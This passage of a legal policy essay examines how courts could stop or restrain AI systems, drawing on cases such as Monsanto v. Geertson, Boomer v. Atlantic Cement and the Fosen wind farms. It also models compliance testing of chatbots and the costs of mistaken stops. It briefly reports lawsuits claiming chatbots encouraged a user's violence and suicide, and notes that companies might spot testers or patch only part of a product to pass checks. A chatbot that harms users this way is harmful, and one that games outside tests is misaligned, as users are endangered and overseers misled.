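In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court overturned the ban by seven votes to one. It held that the judge should not have prevented the department from approving limited planting, for example far from other alfalfa, where the risk might be close to zero. The claimants could sue again if a limited approval threatened them. The justices left the cancellation in place, so the crop remained mostly illegal until the department finished its study and approved it again in January 2011.

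Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, stressing the trial judge's findings that contamination could not be undone and that the department lacked the staff to police its own conditions. His objection would be even stronger against a company that planned to publish a dangerous model's weights, because the company could never recall the copies.

The farmers, unlike Wagner, also had standing. The justices held that a substantial risk of contamination was enough, partly because the farmers would have to pay to test and protect their crops even if the gene never reached them. A hospital that had to strengthen its computer security because of a new AI model could make a similar argument. However, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that is not certainly impending. The hospital would therefore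 need evidence that attackers were already using such models.

Neither case offers an easy way to stop a frontier model. The claimants won by challenging a federal approval, but American developers generally need no federal licence to train or release a model.

### Stopping a nuisance before it starts

A nuisance claim does not depend on a federal approval. A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of land, such as smoke drifting over a garden. A public nuisance interferes with a right that everyone shares, such as public health or safety. In an anticipatory nuisance claim, the claimant asks a court to prevent either kind before it begins, and must usually show that the harm is highly probable. Some courts require near certainty.

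The best-known example comes from Wilsonville, Illinois, where a company with permits from the state's environmental agency buried toxic chemicals beside the village, above an old coal mine. The village argued that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape, and the company's experts disagreed. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. One justice wrote separately that the more severe a threatened harm is, the less likely it needs to be before a court steps in.

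Johnson relies on a 1946 case with similar reasoning. A coal company in Kentucky was removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, because a landslide would kill people only if it fell as a train was passing. The appeal court reversed his decision, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

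In both places, everybody understood how the harm would happen. Mines collapse, and the Kentucky judge had found that some slipping was probable. The experts disagreed about whether and when the ground would give way. With extreme AI risks, experts also disagree about whether the feared chain of events is possible, so a judge would have to take a much larger step to stop a system.

A private person who sues over a public nuisance must normally show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Human extinction would injure everyone in the same way, so a state attorney general, who does not need to show a special injury, would be a better claimant. Some courts also refuse to apply nuisance law to products. Partly for this reason, Oklahoma's highest court in 2021 threw out a $465 million award against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers.

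### What people have tried against AI developers

Some people have proposed using these theories against AI companies. *the ai x risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether laws against public nuisance and reckless endangerment already forbid building a technology that could kill huge numbers of people. The writer, who is not a lawyer, concludes that the bar for such a case in the United States seems quite high.

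One person has sued OpenAI in federal court on several grounds, including public nuisance. In his Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he accuses the company of removing safety measures it had once considered essential. There is no sign that any court has accepted his nuisance claim.

The better-known lawsuits followed deaths. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes several, including one by a father who says that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then to take his own life. These families can claim damages for harm that has already happened. Some also want to change how the chatbot works for other users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents who blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide asked for an order that would, among other things, make the company verify users' ages. Hyperdimensional's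 *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary on the case, calls the complaint well reasoned but objects that such an order amounts to public policy.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a case in which xAI was trying to overturn a law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an American advocacy group that seems a natural organisation to bring a preventive lawsuit, instead filed a brief supporting the law.

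Legal scholars have paid more attention to damages than to preventive orders. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of large judgments can push frontier developers towards safer practices. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed punitive damages in cases about smaller accidents, so that developers also pay for the catastrophe they risked. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

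### Should a court ever do it?

Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the developer has 50 billion, it has no financial reason to worry about the other 950 billion. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. An injunction is the only private remedy that could work in time. A mistaken pause does limited harm because the developer can release the model later, whereas it cannot take back a model that people have already copied. Johnson adds that if judges always refuse to hear these cases, the scientists who run a risky project have the final say on its safety.

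The objection is that the same reasoning could justify stopping almost anything. Suppose delaying a model for a year would cost its developer $10 billion. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $5 million, humanity is worth $40 quadrillion, so a judge who followed the arithmetic should order the delay if the chance of extinction was above one in four million. No expert could honestly swear that it was lower. A rival company, or anyone who disliked the product, could use the same calculation to seek an order. Johnson himself warns that judges could become "marionettes" for frivolous objectors. Delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors, and an American order would not bind a developer in China.

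Preventive orders could also penalize developers that test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, because those results would give claimants their best evidence. A competitor that ran no tests would be harder to sue. Ramakrishnan's concern about damages applies even more strongly to an order that could block a product altogether.

A court therefore cannot use the arithmetic as its test. A judge could reasonably demand evidence about a particular model, such as results showing that it gives a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon. The judge could then issue a narrow order barring the developer from releasing the model until an independent tester had examined it. Developers that test their models and disclose the results would be more exposed to such orders, so lawmakers would need to require the tests from every developer to reduce that disadvantage.

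### Who could enforce a ban on superintelligence?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would settle much of this by statute, but it has not become law. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and procedures for reviewing models.

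*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, leaves enforcement to officials. An agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The summary mentions no right for private people to sue, and since *Sandoval*, courts have been unwilling to read one into a statute that does not provide it. People also could not easily force the agency to act, because American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

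The bill could still help outsiders indirectly. If the agency reviewed and approved models, it would be making the kind of federal decision that the alfalfa farmers challenged. Someone with standing could ask a court to cancel an approval because the agency had skipped a required step.

Congress could go further and let people ask for an order enforcing the pause, without any penalties. The judge would then have to decide only whether a developer had broken the pause or built a banned system, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. This could still be hard, because the ban also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to match human abilities, and experts would disagree about which those are.

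## What if the stop is ignored, or is a mistake?

Even if a claimant wins her case, the system may keep running, because a judge may rule it unlawful without ordering anyone to switch it off, or the company may disobey the order. A stop that takes effect can also turn out to be a mistake that harms other people.

### Invalid licences and working turbines

Some of the Sami, an indigenous people of northern Europe, herd reindeer on the Fosen peninsula in central Norway. In 2010 the Norwegian authorities licensed wind farms on two of the herders' winter pastures, Storheia and Roan. The herders went to court, but the state let building start in 2016, before the case was decided. In 2018 the United Nations asked Norway to halt work at Storheia until the courts had ruled, but Norway did not halt it (Vogt and Alnes, 2026, *Rapport fra Norconsult om Fosenreinen forteller om mulige konsekvenser og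 interessekonflikt*). The project cost 11 billion kroner, roughly $1 billion.

In October 2021, all 11 judges who heard the case in Norway's Supreme Court found that the wind farms had in practice destroyed the winter pastures and violated the herders' right to enjoy their own culture, which an international treaty protects. A lower court had concluded that awarding the herders a large sum to feed fenced-in reindeer through the winter prevented a violation. The Supreme Court thought that solution too uncertain and declared the licences invalid (Supreme Court of Norway, *Licences for wind power development on Fosen ruled invalid*, 2021).

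The turbines at Fosen kept running after the Supreme Court's judgment. The court ruled on whether the licences and the compulsory purchase of land rights were valid, but not on what should follow from the violation, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment*. The government took more than 500 days to apologise and admit that the violation was continuing.

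The southern group of herders settled in December 2023. It agreed to let the turbines run until the licence expires, and in return the operator cannot renew the licence without the group's consent (Norway's Ministry of Energy, *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind*, 2023). The group also receives 7 million kroner a year for 25 years (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Norway*, 2023). The northern group settled on similar terms the following March. The ministry then decided it had no reason to reverse the licences, because the herders now consented. The turbines were still running on the fifth anniversary of the judgment (Dunfjeld-Mølnvik and Eira, *Fem år siden Fosen-dommen*, 2026).

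In June 2026 an appeal court ruled that the licence for Øyfjellet, Norway's largest wind farm, was invalid because officials had not studied its effects properly. As at Fosen, the turbines kept running, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Hålogaland lagmannsrett*, and the company has appealed.

In November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the permits for three offshore oilfields because the government had not properly assessed their environmental effects. The court added that the oil companies were not parties to the case and that their permits did not automatically lapse. The ministry has to reconsider the permits, but the two fields already producing can continue (Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Three Offshore Oilfield Approvals* (2026)).

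In all three cases, the courts treated illegality and remedy as separate questions. When a court finds a permit invalid, somebody must still decide what happens to whatever the company built in the meantime. If the judges don't, the decision falls to the officials who wrongly issued the permit. In *Bridges*, the English judges who found the police's facial recognition unlawful similarly left open what should happen next, which allowed the police to write new rules.

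Suppose a court declared that the invented city had adopted its fraud system unlawfully, and the city then took 26 months to settle, as the Norwegian authorities did with the southern herders. At 200 a month, the city would freeze another 5,200 people's payments, and by the claimants' figure 1,560 of those people would have done nothing wrong. The claimants should therefore ask for both a declaration and an order that states what must stop and by what date. If the vendor would have to help stop the system, they should sue it along with the city.

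They should also ask early. Halting Fosen in 2016 would have meant a delay, but by 2021 it would have meant abandoning an 11-billion-kroner project.

### Paying to continue

A judge can also order a defendant to stop, but lift the order if the defendant pays damages. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, neighbours sued a cement plant near Albany, New York, over dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial court found that the plant was a nuisance and put the permanent damage to the seven owners' properties at $185,000 in total. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant, which employed over 300 people.

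New York's rule had favoured the neighbours. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had earlier ordered a pulp mill worth more than a million dollars to stop polluting a farmer's stream, although his loss was small. It abandoned that approach in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), telling the trial court to ban the nuisance but lift the ban once the company had paid for the permanent damage. The trial court could change the $185,000 figure. According to WikiLawSchool's *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, most of the owners then settled, and the court ordered the last one to accept $175,000. If that is right, the company probably paid well over $185,000 in all.

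The judges had considered an order that would take effect in 18 months unless the company solved the dust problem. The majority rejected it because a solution depended on research by the whole cement industry, and because the company would just ask for extensions. One judge, Matthew Jasen, preferred the delayed order. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" and argued that a company which had paid once would have no further reason to clean up. The majority thought that the risk of having to make such payments would encourage research.

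Jasen's objection seems to me too strong for a single plant, because a company that pays for all the damage it causes at least faces the cost.

But the payment covered only the owners who had sued, and other people breathed the same dust.

The *Boomer* solution would work badly for welfare claimants. The New York payment also bound anyone who later bought the neighbours' land, so it could settle the matter permanently. A payment to this year's claimants would do nothing for the people the system flags next year. If a court let the city continue the freezes in return for money, it would have to make the city pay for each wrongful freeze, and someone would have to keep track of them.

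### What a capped penalty buys

In the Dutch case over Grok's undressing images, *Offlimits v. X.AI*, the penalty of €100,000 a day stops at €10 million for each company. The cost of disobeying for *T* days is therefore

$$C(T) = \min(100{,}000 \times T,\; 10{,}000{,}000)$$

A company that ignored the order from the day of the judgment, 26 March 2026, would have reached the maximum penalty after 100 days, in early July. It would then owe nothing more under that order for continuing to disobey, and Offlimits would have to ask a court for a new one. The three companies together could owe €30 million, but each would still reach its limit after 100 days.

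If the banned function earned a company €50,000 a day, the company would lose a net €50,000 a day by disobeying for the first 100 days and gain the same amount each day afterwards, so it would break even on day 200. A company that expected to hold out for longer would do better to pay the penalty than to obey. This ignores damage to its reputation and the chance of a harsher second order, which would probably matter more to a large company than the money.

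Courts have reason to limit penalties, because a company that misreads an order in good faith should not go bankrupt over it. A judge could set a limit and still protect the claimant by scheduling a hearing before the penalty runs out, say on day 60, to be held if the breach is continuing.

The money may be hard to collect from two of the three companies, which are American, because American courts often refuse to enforce foreign penalties. The third company is Irish, and EU law makes it fairly easy to enforce a Dutch court's penalty in Ireland.

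Penalties work differently against a city because the money comes out of the same budget as the benefits. A judge might do better to order the city to pay a fixed sum to each person whose benefits it wrongly freezes, so that the money at least goes to the people affected.

### How can outsiders check that a model has changed?

The Dutch order requires the companies to give Offlimits a written account of their compliance, but that account is only their own claim. To check it, Offlimits has to test a model that runs on computers it does not control.

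A chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so one refusal shows little. A tester can write a fixed set of requests, send each one many times before and after the deadline, and compare how often the model complies. If it refuses 300 requests in a row, she can be about 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 1% of requests like hers. That may not be enough, because if users sent 100,000 such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would still produce 1,000 images.

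The test also has weaknesses that sending more requests won't solve. The company might recognise the tester's account, or fix the website but not the app. She cannot tell whether the company has retrained the model or only added a filter, which it could remove in minutes. She would need to repeat the test without warning, from ordinary accounts and on every version of the product.

Claimants cannot test the fraud system this way, but they can monitor payments. Suppose 1,000 of the city's 40,000 claimants belong to the Association and report any freeze. If the city secretly kept freezing 200 people a month, about five of them would be members, and the chance that none were would be about 0.6%. If the city froze only 50 people a month, the chance that no member was affected would be about 28% in the first month and 2% over three months.

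It is better to word an order in terms of payments, which claimants can check from their bank statements. They can check whether "no payment may stop because of a flag alone" is being followed, but not whether "the vendor shall correct the model" is. Where outsiders can't see the effects, the order should give an independent auditor access to the system's logs.

### Whom a mistaken stop could hurt

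A breast screening trial in Sweden shows what people can lose when an AI system is stopped. Two radiologists normally read each scan, and half of the trial's roughly 106,000 women had their scans read this way. For the other half, AI helped radiologists spot cancers and decided whether one or two of them should read each scan, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

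*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got the all-clear. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, gained the most, with screening finding 71.1% of their cancers with AI and 60% without it.

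These percentages leave out how many women are involved, but the trial's other results supply it. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). If *s* is the share of cancers that screening finds and *i* is the rate between screenings, the rate found at screening is

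$$d = \frac{i \times s}{1-s}$$

This gives detection rates of about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Suppose a region screens 100,000 women a year with the software, and a court suspends it for three months. About 25,000 women would go back to ordinary double reading, and screening would miss about 36 more cancers. Many of these women would be diagnosed later and treated successfully, and some of the cancers might never have made anyone ill, but for some women the delay would matter a great deal.

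A woman might understandably ask for that suspension if a single radiologist read her scan and missed her cancer. She might believe that a second reader would have caught it, and she could be right. The 36 women could not argue against her in court because nobody would know who they were, and they are as scattered and hard to organise as the people a bad system harms.

One trial does not settle whether another hospital's software is any good, so a judge would need evidence about the system in front of her. The stakes also differ in the invented city, where a mistaken stop mostly costs public money that the city can try to recover. A judge could reasonably demand stronger evidence before stopping a cancer test than before stopping a payment freeze.

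### Bargaining with a veto

Someone who can stop a system can demand money to let it continue. The judges in *Boomer* worried about this when they rejected the 18-month deadline, since the threat of closure would put pressure on the company to pay. If closing the plant would have cost the company its whole $45 million investment, any payment between that amount and the seven owners' $185,000 in losses would have left both sides better off than closure. With an unconditional order, the owners could have held out for a sum near the top of that range.

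Giving seven owners separate vetoes makes things worse. If each had demanded $6.5 million, the total would have been $45.5 million, and the company would have closed the plant rather than pay, even though everyone would have preferred a deal.

Bargaining isn't always abuse. The Fosen herders used their court judgment to obtain an income and a veto over any renewal of the licences, which was more than the court had given them. But a settlement serves the people who negotiate it. The state also promised the herders extra winter pasture, ideally for the winter of 2026/27. A consultant's report in September 2026 found that the proposed area was suitable, but that using it could harm wild reindeer and lead to serious conflict with landowners and neighbouring herders, none of whom had been part of the original dispute.

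The Claimants' Association could face a similar temptation. The city might offer it a larger grant to overlook a bad audit, and its staff might sincerely believe that the money would help claimants more than a stop would. The rules could forbid the Association to take money for itself for dropping a case, and require a judge to approve any settlement, as American judges do in class actions. But approval takes time, and a judge might reject a deal that most claimants wanted.

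Claimants may also disagree about the system. Suppose the same software approves straightforward claims in a day, while staff take three weeks. Most claimants would have a reason to keep it, but the Association would hear mainly from people whose payments the software had frozen. A majority vote would be unfair to the people wrongly flagged, who will always be a minority. An order that ended the freezes but kept the quick approvals would suit nearly everyone.

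### How often do challengers abuse their power?

California's environmental-review law is often cited as an example of abuse. It lets a wide range of people, including rival businesses and trade unions, sue over a building project that a public body has approved without a proper study. Critics say some of them use the environment as a pretext to delay a competitor or win a labour agreement, and drop the case once they get what they want. In 2025 the state exempted many housing projects in built-up areas from the law.

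This is hard to measure because the deals are often private, and a suit brought for a selfish reason may still identify a real fault in the study. The modest number of citizen suits under federal environmental laws suggests that a broad right to sue need not flood the courts, but it doesn't show the claimants' motives. A low success rate doesn't prove abuse either. The Fosen herders suffered repeated setbacks in the legal system, and their record in 2020 might have made them look obstructive, but they went on to win in the Supreme Court by 11 votes to none.

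The herders at Øyfjellet lost in a district court in 2024 and won on appeal in 2026. A lawmaker who wants to deter bad challenges without also deterring cases like theirs has to consider how each safeguard burdens an honest claimant.

### What the safeguards cost

In American federal courts, a claimant who gets a preliminary injunction must normally provide security, which is money to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges can set a token amount, and often do in public-interest cases. Requiring security for the full loss would exclude poor claimants more reliably than weak claims. If a judge demanded the $50,000 that a pause might cost the invented city, no welfare claimant could pay, but a rival software company with a weak case could.

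Time limits stop a challenge from becoming a permanent veto. But a 100-day limit on the Association's stay would reward the city for producing its records slowly. If they arrived on day 95, the Association would have five days to use them. The law could pause the limit until the city hands them over. A fixed limit would still work only if the tribunal could decide in time, and the Fosen case spent about seven years in the courts.

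An emergency override lets the operator restart the system before the dispute is settled. A hospital would need one if double reading for every woman meant that results took months. But an override can also quickly undo a claimant's victory and send her back to court. American agencies can override a bid protest once a contract exists on the ground that going ahead is in the country's best interests. A city could meet a test like that far too easily. An override could instead require a specific danger to people and expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it.

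Partial stops usually harm the claimant least, but the operator can do the same thing under another name, for instance by replacing the six-week freeze with a six-week "verification period". Wording the order in terms of late payments would prevent this. A partial stop also helps little if the harmful function cannot be separated from the rest of the system, as with a driverless car that fails to stop for school buses.

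A minimum number of claimants keeps one angry person from stopping a system that thousands rely on. But a rule requiring ten would have kept the seven owners in *Boomer* out of court, and small minorities like the Fosen herders would struggle to meet any high minimum. For the fraud system, the audit is a better safeguard, because ten wrong flags out of 50 are evidence of a real problem however many people complain.

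Each safeguard may look modest, but together they can block many well-founded challenges. If each of the five independently turned away one in five such challenges, only about a third would get through (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With three safeguards, about half would.

The invented city could do without security or a minimum number, because the audit already filters out weak claims. It would still need a narrow override and a time limit on any stay that began before an audit. If a stop covered only the freezes, the city would have little reason to use the override.
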